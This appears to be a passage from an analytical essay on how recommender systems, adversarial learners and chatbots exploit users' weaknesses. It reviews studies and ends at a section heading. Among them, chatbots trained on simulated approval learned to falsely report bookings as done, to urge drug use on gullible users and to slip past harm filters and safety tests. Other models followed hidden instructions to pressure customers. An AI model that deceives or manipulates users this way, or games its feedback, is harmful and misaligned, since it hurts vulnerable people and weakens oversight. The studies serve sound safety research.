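A company that exploits its users risks its reputation, and optimising engagement over a longer horizon can account for that risk. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains clicks now but reduces trust in the feed later. If a misleading headline gains 0.5 clicks now and loses 0.1 in every later session, it reduces total clicks once the system counts more than five later sessions. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But the same change makes it worthwhile for the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he never comes to resent it. A longer horizon therefore discourages exploits that drive users away but can reward slow ones that users come to accept. Reputation also gives little protection against targeted manipulation, because if a chatbot manipulates 2 users in 100, the other 98 can honestly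 recommend it.

Competition does not necessarily stop firms from exploiting people. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example, competing banks charge the same overdraft fees as a monopolist, because naive customers don't expect to pay them and so don't compare them. The banks compete on the account fee instead, using the money from naive customers to lower it for everyone. When a quarter of customers are naive, each naive customer gains $4.13 and each of the others gains $5.13. If all the banks learn who is naive, these gains fall to $3 and $5, and the banks gain nothing. Johnen (2015) finds that firms compete less when each knows which of its own customers are naive, and that sharing this information among firms would leave consumers better off. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open what competition would do in their model. A rival feed that is easier to put down would attract people who know they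 have a problem, but not those who think they watch for only ten minutes.

Users may also learn. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a platform could not manipulate a user who treated every unexpected offer as a trick, but it also could not use its knowledge to help that user. How much people learn in practice seems to vary. The frequent sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' survey still overestimated how well they would do, whereas Allcott and colleagues' phone users predicted their screen time quite accurately but still used their phones more than they wanted to. Most of the learning about screen time may therefore already have happened without solving the problem. The models of naive customers fit gambling and credit better than scrolling.

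Unlike advertising, a flat subscription removes the most direct motive for maximising engagement, because a viewer pays the same for 100 hours a month as for 10. But charging users doesn't always make manipulation unprofitable. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, all the platform's revenue comes from prices that users pay, yet it still promotes glossy products, which seem better than they are, when the gloss lasts. Subscriptions also introduce another susceptibility. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe firms that raise prices for customers whose contracts renew automatically. All the customers expect to look for a better deal in time, but the naive ones fail to do so. A subscription service may profit most from people who have forgotten they subscribe.

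Subscription companies also have to predict who will renew, and recent viewing is an obvious clue. If they therefore train a recommender to increase viewing, they bring back the objective that the flat fee seemed to remove. Training it on renewals directly would avoid this, but renewals come months later, so the system would have to plan over a long period, in which changing the subscriber can raise the chance of renewal.

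## Experiments in which a learning system found people's weak points

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed learned to polarise its users, but the researchers had programmed those users to be susceptible to polarisation. A harder test is to train a learning system on records of real people's behaviour and see whether it can steer other people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports such a test, using three simple games.

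As the tables of clips showed, choosing a different stimulus for each person helps only if people's weaknesses differ. So far, experiments have found weaknesses that most people share and weaknesses typical of a certain type of person, but none has clearly found a weakness unique to one person.

### Steering people in three games

A system that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers will provide. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore first trained a small neural network to imitate people. It learned to predict each person's next choice from records of people playing a game normally, and it kept a running summary of that person's choices and rewards. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer this network towards a goal they had set. Finally, the adversary played against new people. In the first and third games,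 the imitation network followed the person's moves without making any choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it to decide its next move. In the second game, the adversary played without the summary.

In the first game, people chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favour the target by giving it more rewards. But it decided before every choice which squares would pay, and players never saw a reward on the square they hadn't picked.

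The researchers trained the imitation network on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who picked the target 70 percent of the time. One might expect 50 percent, since both options carried equal rewards. The adversary reached 76.4 percent against the imitation network, so it lost some of its advantage with real people.

In simulated games, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square, so those rewards were used up without the player seeing them. It also rewarded the target less often, to save rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more whenever the player strayed. For example, a player might find 20 rewards in 70 picks of the target and 3 in 30 picks of the other square. This player's picks of the target were rewarded 29 percent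 of the time and picks of the other square 10 percent, although both squares had 25 rewards to give.

Most people share the weakness exploited here, which is judging an option by the rewards they have seen. But the adversary adapted its timing to the player. One simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each such try, when the player was likely to miss it.

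The second game tested self-restraint. Over 350 rounds, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. One round in ten showed the rare shape, and the adversary could only choose when these rounds came. Since it knew nothing about the player, it could only use a weakness that people had in common. The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the rare shapes at random times.

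Changing only the timing produced 23 percent more errors. People in the training data had become more likely to press the bar by mistake as the game went on, and the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put players on their guard. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result doesn't cover the people who found the task hardest.

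The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to send back. The adversary played the partner. The researchers trained one version of it to maximise its own earnings and another to make both players' total earnings equal.

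The selfish version sent back a lot in the early rounds, up to 75 percent if the person had invested very little. Once it had won the person's trust, it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it sent back nothing. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a partner that repaid at random. The fair version played with 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than random repayment did. If a person invested 10 units, for example, it received 30 and sent back about a third, which left both players with about 20. The researchers built both versions from the same data on human behaviour, so only the difference in objective made the selfish one exploit people.

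Trust was also the weak point in *Learning to Lie*, a newer experiment in which three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team. The people did not know that the assistant was working against them. It used a model of how their trust in it changed to steer the group's decisions to the team's disadvantage. This worked both with a model based on earlier research and with one learned from data.

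### Tactics that worked on people failed on an algorithm

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square game against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary got the algorithm to pick the target 73.4 percent of the time. They then had the two adversaries swap opponents.

| | Against the Q-learning algorithm | Against the imitation of people |
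|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learning | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained on the imitation of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary had learned the weak points of one kind of learner and lost most of its power against the other kind. An earlier simulation had suggested this. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, introduced the two-square game and calculated that there are about 6 × 10^46 ways to fix the 50 rewards in advance. A computer search that used the correct model of the chooser found a sequence that led the simulated chooser to pick the target 64 percent of the time. A sequence designed for the wrong model produced only 53 percent, slightly less than the 55 percent from one that followed simple rules of thumb.

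A company that wants to steer people therefore needs a good model of how they behave, and large platforms have the data to build one. But because these swaps were between a model of people and an algorithm, they don't show that tactics learned from one person would fail on another.

### How much adapting to the player added

Dezfouli and colleagues never tested adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries on people in the same game, so their results can't show how much of the 70 percent came from adapting to each player's moves.

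The nearest comparison is a competition that used the same two-square game. Researchers submitted either fixed sequences of rewards or rules that reacted to the player's choices, and the organisers tested the entries on more than 3,000 people. The winning entry reacted to the player but involved no machine learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, by the entry's designers, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), explains that they started from the idea that people like regularity. At first, every second pick of the target earned a reward, then every third, then every fourth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again.

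Under the winning rule, players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as they did against Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary. The two versions of the rule beat the best fixed sequence by about 5 percentage points (95 percent confidence intervals 3 to 8 and 2 to 7), so that sequence must have reached about 65 percent. If chance is 50 percent, the fixed sequence produced about three-quarters of the winning rule's effect without using any information about the player.

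Even the remaining quarter may not all come from adapting, because the winning rule also used the appeal of a pattern. The rule followed the same steps with everybody. It reacted to what a player had just done, but it did not learn which players liked patterns and which liked surprises. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the competition organisers' paper, reports that schedules based on mathematical models of learning were the most successful way to shape choices, although the hand-written rule had the highest score of any entry.

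Under the winning rule, players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Players were trying to earn as much as they could, so the rule worked against their aim. But the difference was worth only three or four cents, and people might explore more if a wrong choice meant losing an evening or a month's rent.

### Predicting who can be steered

*Attractor Inversion*, a follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether a player's earlier behaviour shows how easy they will be to steer. It covers the two-square game and the space-bar game, and uses a much smaller imitation network. This network's internal summary consists of only four numbers, so the researchers could see what the adversary had changed.

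If someone keeps picking the same square and never gets a reward, their preference in the model eventually settles at a stable level (a fixed point). This level was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under the adversary, where 0 means no preference. If these are log-odds, as the units suggest, the chance of choosing that square rose from 44 to 75 percent. The model's response to rewarded choices did not measurably change. The adversary seems to have changed how people reacted to getting no reward, which fits its tactic of making rewards on the target rarer once the player had settled on it.

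People's baseline fixed points predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for just over a third of the variation between people. The 36 percent of people who resisted the adversary had started out with almost no preference.

If George and colleagues measured susceptibility as a shift from the baseline, part of this correlation would appear even if everyone were equally easy to steer. Suppose the adversary moves everyone to a preference of +1. A person who starts at −1 shifts by 2, and a person who starts at +0.5 shifts by 0.5. The baseline then predicts the shift perfectly, with a slope of −1. The study found a slope of −0.86. A more convincing test would use a person's play in one game to predict how far an adversary could steer them in another.

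Even if the prediction holds up, it ranks people by how well a single tactic works on them. It doesn't show that different tactics work best on different people, which specific susceptibility would require.

George and colleagues propose using their method to audit apps for hidden steering. An auditor would fit the small network to a user's records, calculate the user's fixed point after unrewarded choices, and raise an alarm if that point drifted outside the range found in people whom nobody was steering. They hope this would reveal manipulation before the user's behaviour visibly changed, and that the baseline could identify in advance the users most at risk.

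False alarms could be a serious problem when an audit is used to identify individual users who were steered. Suppose an app secretly steers 1,000 of its million users, and the audit flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. The audit would work better as a test of a whole platform. If it flags 1 percent of users on an app that steers no one and 20 percent on another app, the second is worth investigating, even if nobody can tell which of its users it steered.

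An auditor would also need records from people nobody was steering, which may be hard to find for a commercial feed. A feed also offers thousands of videos rather than the experiment's two squares. A company that wanted to exploit its users could use the same baseline to choose its targets.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

The games allowed only a few moves, but a chatbot can say almost anything, which gives a learning system many more ways to find a weakness. Williams and colleagues studied this in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training.

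In four settings, the chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

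| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings, where the booking tool always failed | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
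| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further rounds. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory.

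Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbots were using weaknesses the simulated users already had. The team also tried planning horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful.

The booking chatbot relied on a limitation that all users share, since none of them could see that the tool had failed. Therapy is different because many people would rate honest advice higher than encouragement. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which only some of the therapy users were gameable. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

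Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other users proper advice. In one example, a chatbot trained with 10 percent gameable users responded to two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through his shifts. The versions differed only in their character traits. The chatbot told the version with a dependent character to take the drug and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

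### A favourite colour was enough

Because a note calling someone gullible makes that user easy to pick out, the researchers also tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

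A system can therefore target a vulnerable group without any concept of vulnerability, as long as some detail in users' profiles tends to go with the feedback it is optimised to get. Removing sensitive labels from user profiles would not prevent this if harmless details carried the same information.

In another version without notes, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. With the rewards from the earlier example (+1 for manipulating a gameable user and −1 for anyone else), the average reward per user would be 0.275 if half the users were gameable, but −0.181 if only 2 percent were. The 2 percent result therefore depends on how clearly the notes identified the gameable users.

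The chatbot had learned to target a type of person. The researchers had divided the users into two groups and told the model that played the users how each group would react. In the overspending conversations, for instance, every gameable user wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending. No user had an unusual weakness for the chatbot to discover. Real people might have such weaknesses, but a chatbot trained on pooled feedback would get very few examples of each.

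### Safety data, filters and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to add ordinary safety data, taken from public collections of human judgments about harmless replies, to every round of training. Even when this made up 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

The other was a filter, in which a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of training and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tested four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the trip.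 The filter often missed this tactic, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

The team found that many subtly manipulative conversations had passed the filter in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed were mostly harmless, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

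Standard safety tests didn't reveal much either. The researchers tested whether the chatbots changed their answers or feedback to suit a user's stated opinion, and whether they completed sentences in offensive ways. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and therapy chatbots trained with only 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from it. Such tests contain few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbots' scores without making them much less harmful to users, so a company that relied on the scores could have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

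A language model could detect the open encouragement in the therapy conversations when the researchers showed it examples from the setting used in training. But outside testers can't normally see a company's training conversations, and the same check often failed on subtler manipulation.

Reading the chatbots' reasoning was not a reliable way to catch harmful advice. The researchers asked some of the therapy chatbots to write out their reasons before replying. The chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning led a chatbot to drop such advice in only one case. Sometimes the notes described a plan to use the person's dependence. However, the instructions had urged the model to keep questioning its motives, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

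### Larger models and real people

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, including a larger model with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again increased significantly. These models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones.

Williams and colleagues did not test the training on real users, which would have been expensive and, in a setting such as therapy, hard to justify ethically. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Participants in that study judged answers to factual and coding questions, so the stakes were lower. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms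 known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but it doesn't establish that the training was the cause.

Later experiments, including *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), had real people talk to manipulative chatbots. These experiments measured how the chatbots affected people, but not what a chatbot learns from its users' feedback.

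Newer models can target a vulnerable type of customer without such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then added an instruction, hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the assistant used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

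To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, to those who said the opposite. For example, if the hidden instruction raises the share of replies that use the customer's finances as pressure from 1 to 15 percent when money is tight, and from 1 to 5 percent when it isn't, the targeting effect is 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points.

The assistants were harsher on customers who expressed some kinds of vulnerability, but not others. Across nine open models, the effect was 10.4 points for customers with money problems and 6.7 for those who felt anxious. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were not targeted more than others, and for those who said they didn't understand the subject, the effect was 3.4 points in the opposite direction.

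Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the hidden goal and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, so a capable model does not have to behave this way. The customers were scripted, though, and the researchers did not measure whether real people would have given in.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect the manipulation from the conversation alone. General-purpose language models that judged the replies averaged at most 62 percent accuracy. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Such data can easily include common vulnerabilities like money trouble and anxiety, but a weakness that only one person has would be much harder to include.

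## Content generated for one person

A recommender can only choose from existing content, whereas a generative model can make new content to hold one person's attention. The content doesn't have to appeal to anyone else, and the model can use the person's reaction to each item to adjust the next. In principle, this could produce content that is much harder to resist than anything in a personalised feed, but the gains that researchers and companies have measured so far are mostly small.

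### From finding an item to making one

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, write the difference as two formulas for choosing a video advertisement:

selection: $v = \arg\max_{v \in P} U(v \mid u, p, c)$

generation: $v = \arg\max_{v \in V} U(v \mid u, p, c)$

Here $U$ is how well video $v$ works on user $u$, given the product $p$ and the context $c$. $P$ is the set of existing videos, and $V$ is the set of all videos the system could make. If $V$ includes everything in $P$, the best video in $V$ is at least as good as the best in $P$. But the system has to find that video, and it can only estimate $U$ before the user has watched.

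Suppose one viewer's watch times across items follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The table shows the viewer's expected watch time for the item with the highest predicted watch time.

| Items to choose from | If predictions are perfect | If predictions correlate at 0.5 with watch time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10,000 | 69 seconds | 49 seconds |
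| 1,000,000 | 79 seconds | 54 seconds |

Having more items to choose from helps, but each hundredfold increase adds less than the one before. A system with mediocre predictions choosing from a million items does no better than one with perfect predictions choosing from a hundred. A good model of the viewer is therefore more useful to a generator than unlimited variety.

Cheap production matters most for rare tastes. If a video costs $1,000 to make and earns one cent per view, it needs 100,000 views to pay for itself. If it costs one cent, it needs only one. Costs have fallen quickly. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a surge in explainer videos after the AI model Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026. To make these videos, the model writes a program that draws every frame. The paper comes from a team of professional video makers who used to spend five days on a five-minute science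 video and now make three to five a day.

People worry about a loop in which a system generates an item, observes the reaction, updates its estimate of what works and generates again. Suppose a system can make a true-crime clip at any level of menace from 0 to 10. It starts at 5, and the viewer watches for 20 seconds. A clip at level 4 holds the viewer for 15 seconds and one at level 6 for 26, so the system moves to 6 and tries 7. It can do this without a model of why menace works on this person. It stops when more menace no longer increases viewing time, much as the gull chicks' pecking peaked at rods of a certain thickness.

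Real clips differ in many ways. With 20 adjustable features, trying each one a step up and a step down takes 40 clips, or 20 minutes of viewing at half a minute each. A single watch time is also weak evidence, because the viewer may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the clip, such as a ringing doorbell. Practical systems would have to change several features at once and use data from other viewers.

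Xu and colleagues sketch such a loop for advertising. One AI agent plans an advertisement from a profile of the user, a second produces it, a third checks its quality and looks for deception or misuse of private information, and a fourth tries to identify which creative decisions caused the user's reaction. The profile can include "implicit needs" and whether the person is sensitive to price. Advertisements can build on one another, first establishing a need, then introducing the product and finally pressing for a purchase. A system that optimised the whole sequence would plan further ahead, and changing the person could then improve its results. The design is so far a proposal with demonstrations and small benchmarks.

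### The "digital heroin" forecast

The best-known warning about this loop is *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Khraishi and colleagues argue that generative models will soon shorten the loop to seconds and tailor their output in real time. They warn that if companies reward these models for engagement, they will create "digital heroin", media that people consume more compulsively than any before it. They expect adolescents to be especially vulnerable and want governments to regulate such systems much as they regulate addictive substances.

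Their evidence comes from clinical observations of social media addiction and research on dopamine. It covers existing media and rewards, but the forecast is about a product that was not yet in wide use. The starting point has support from a review of 42 studies of short videos, with nearly 30,000 participants. DW reports that the review identified three features that distinguish these platforms from television: personalised algorithms, unpredictable endless scrolling and rapid switching between videos. A generated feed would have all three, but replacing the videos with generated ones wouldn't necessarily make the feed much harder to leave.

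The closest evidence about generation comes from people who say they are addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found that a central theme in their accounts was getting exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. One user kept thinking about how to continue the many stories they had created. These accounts suggest how generation might contribute to compulsive use, but they cannot show how often it does. Researchers also disagree about whether to call such use addiction. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), an opinion piece in Claims Journal, acknowledges that the science is unsettled, although the researcher who wrote it considers the evidence for addictive properties strong.

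I think that speed of production was never the only obstacle.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) points out that generative AI has moved the bottleneck in advertising from making messages to evaluating them. Real users' responses are noisy, and a company can test only a few versions at a time. The problem is worse for content made for a single viewer, because one person provides far less feedback than a campaign's audience.

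The comparison with heroin is also weak, because a clip, unlike a drug, can only affect viewers through what they see, hear and have learned to want. A clip loses its appeal with repetition, although a generator can keep supplying new ones. People also watch things partly to talk about them with friends, which is harder when nobody else has seen them. Existing feeds are already well tailored, so there may be little room for improvement.

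None of these objections rules out serious harm to a minority. A feed could also do harm without being as powerful as heroin. Nicotine may be the better comparison, since its easy availability probably adds to its high lifetime rate of dependence.

### Images tuned to one brain

Laboratory experiments can test whether a stimulus made for one individual works better than the best stimulus for everyone. The method began with single neurons in monkeys. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluates a system that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The generator turns lists of numbers into pictures, and the experimenters record how strongly a neuron fires in response to each one. The algorithm keeps the lists that produced the most effective pictures, then mixes and slightly alters them to make the next generation. It uses only the neuron's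 responses and requires no theory of the neuron's function.

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues instead used a computer model of the monkey visual system to guide the design of the images. Neurons fired about 40 percent more at these images than at natural ones. But a neuron's firing rate is weak evidence of how an animal will behave, and even weaker evidence that a person will be unable to stop watching.

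Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tried the same idea on people. They built models that predicted how face-processing areas in eight people's brains respond to pictures, then scanned six new volunteers. After the first scan, they fitted a personal model for each volunteer by weighting the eight existing models differently. In the second scan, each volunteer saw images tuned to them using their personal model, images tuned to the other volunteers, and images tuned to the group.

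Comparing the volunteers' own generated images with other people's provides a control that the TikTok brain scans lacked. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more strongly four face areas responded to the volunteers' own images than to other people's.

| Brain area | Own images compared with the group's | Own images compared with other volunteers' |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area 1, the target | −0.002 | 0.074 |
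| Fusiform face area 2 | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.122 | 0.134* |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Personal tuning beat the group optimum in one area, which was not the one Gu and colleagues had targeted. When they selected existing photographs instead of generating images, personally chosen photographs did no better than those chosen for the group. This fits the idea that generation can exploit individual differences that selection misses. However, there were only six volunteers, and the personal models used only about 2 percent as much data per person as the original eight.

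Brain signals can also steer a generator directly. *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020) describes using them as feedback to produce images matching what a participant had in mind. The University of Helsinki describes a later experiment in which Michiel Spapé and colleagues showed artificial faces to 30 volunteers and recorded their brain activity through scalp electrodes. The volunteers only had to concentrate on the faces they found attractive. The system used these signals to generate new faces for each person. In a double-blind test against matched controls, the new faces agreed with that person's preferences more than 80 percent of the time.

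The university's account doesn't mention a comparison with one face designed to appeal to the whole group, so the 80 percent figure can't show how much individual tuning added. Co-author Tuukka Ruotsalo told Digital Trends that some faces looked alike across participants, but that the model did capture personal features. The experiment also measured attraction, which is closer to liking than to wanting, and a person can find a face beautiful without having trouble looking away.

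### What tailoring adds to persuasion

The best measurements of the benefit of tailoring come from studies of persuasive text, because researchers can randomly assign people to tailored or untailored messages. The measured benefit ranges from almost none to large.

In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, political leaning or moral values. Across experiments with 1,788 participants, the personalised messages were more influential than others. In several experiments, however, the evidence for this was that people who scored higher on a trait gave higher ratings to messages written for that trait, and someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind or buying anything.

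Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured 900 participants' opinions before and after a debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts and the human and AI opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Salvi and colleagues also report this as an 81 percent increase in odds (64.4 / 35.6 ≈ 1.81), with a wide confidence interval of 26 to 161 percent.

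The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 given personal facts with human opponents who had none, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any difference in skill between GPT-4 and people. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, but having one significant result and one non-significant result doesn't establish how much the facts added.

In a study of 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) compared political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to participants' demographic and political details with untailored messages from the same model. The messages were persuasive, but on average the tailored ones were not measurably more persuasive than the untailored ones.

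A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Several methods of personalising the conversations together added less than half a percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training models to be persuasive increased their effect by up to 51 percent, and prompting them with a better strategy increased it by up to 27 percent. In this setting, a company that wanted to influence people would have gained far more from making its messages more persuasive on average than from matching them to individuals.

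Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they compare tailoring with different things. Suppose three messages change people's attitudes by the following numbers of points, which are invented.

| | Written for introverts | Written for extraverts | Best general message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Extraverts | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |

The matched message works 50 percent better than the mismatched one, but only 9 percent better than the best general message. A study can measure the 50 percent gain by testing people's reactions to messages written for somebody else, but a company deciding whether to personalise needs to know the 9 percent gain.

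Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) targeted people with existing political messages and found that this beat showing everyone the best single message by 70 percent or more when all the messages concerned the same policy. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and targeting people by more than one characteristic added no measurable benefit.

The effect of personalisation also depends on what information the system has. It is hard to tell from someone's age and party affiliation why they hold a particular view. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to the specific evidence that people gave for a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The control group discussed an unrelated topic, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of tailoring. But it suggests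 why demographic details may add little to a conversation, since a chatbot already adapts to what the person says. Correcting a false belief with evidence is also not an exploit, even when the answer is closely tailored to the person.

*HLLM-Creator* (2025) tested personalised titles for search advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. When the system selected a personalised title, that title drew 1.8 percent more clicks than the best alternative.

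The system wrote titles for 256 groups of users, because writing one for every person and advertisement would have cost too much. In an offline test on 500 examples, fully individual titles had a 5.4 percent advantage over the group titles, or about 27 more wins than losses. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the titles, so the test doesn't show that people would have clicked more. It suggests that individual tailoring can improve on group titles, but that fairly coarse groups already provide much of the benefit.

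### Generated feeds and advertising in use

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched Vibes and Sora, two feeds of short AI-generated videos. At launch, both feeds still mainly selected from clips that users had made by typing instructions. OpenAI said it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent. The explainer videos that spread in autumn 2026 also reach people through ordinary recommendation, and according to *After One-Click Video*, the platforms have published no figures for them.

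Kuaishou has gone further by linking the recommender to the generator. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for advertising on its platform, which has more than 400 million daily users. The recommender predicts a user's interests as two sets of codes, one for subject matter and one for style. A language model turns the codes into instructions for each shot, and AI agents then produce the pictures, sound and effects. In one example, the system infers that a woman aged 25 to 34 is interested in baby care and bargains, and makes an advertisement to match.

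Training rewards the system mainly for user feedback, including clicks, likes and purchases, and also for predicted engagement. Video quality and fit with the user's interests act as constraints, and the reward includes no penalty for purchases that people later regret.

In Kuaishou's experiment, advertising revenue rose by 1.87 percent over a strong existing system. The new interest codes alone, used only to select existing videos, raised revenue by 0.90 percent, so generation and the training that went with it added just under 1 percent. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 1.87 percent rise to generation. They do not report whether people watched for longer than they intended.

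The loop is also slower and less personal than the one Khraishi and colleagues describe. The recommender takes about a tenth of a second, but producing a video takes about three minutes. Kuaishou therefore stores finished videos by interest code and reuses them for anyone whose predicted interests match. If no stored video matches, it shows the closest one and queues the missing one to be made. Cheng and colleagues plan to make the system fast enough to generate videos on demand.

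Chatbots already generate text for one person in real time, and companies have begun to connect them to advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements and other content on its platforms in most countries. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Under such a policy, the conversation can affect which advertisement a person sees without the advertiser's goals shaping the chatbot's advice.

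Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and preferred answers with hidden advertisements. Optimising a chatbot for user ratings could therefore lead it to conceal its aim, although the study didn't test whether people bought more or found the chatbot harder to stop using.

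## What chatbots and AI companions do to different users

A chatbot writes for one person at a time, so it could in principle attract some users much more strongly than others. To test this, researchers need people who talk to the same chatbot many times, because susceptibility may not show in a single conversation. Several trials and surveys have covered thousands of users and found large differences between them, but none tested the effect of letting a chatbot learn what works on each person.

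### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

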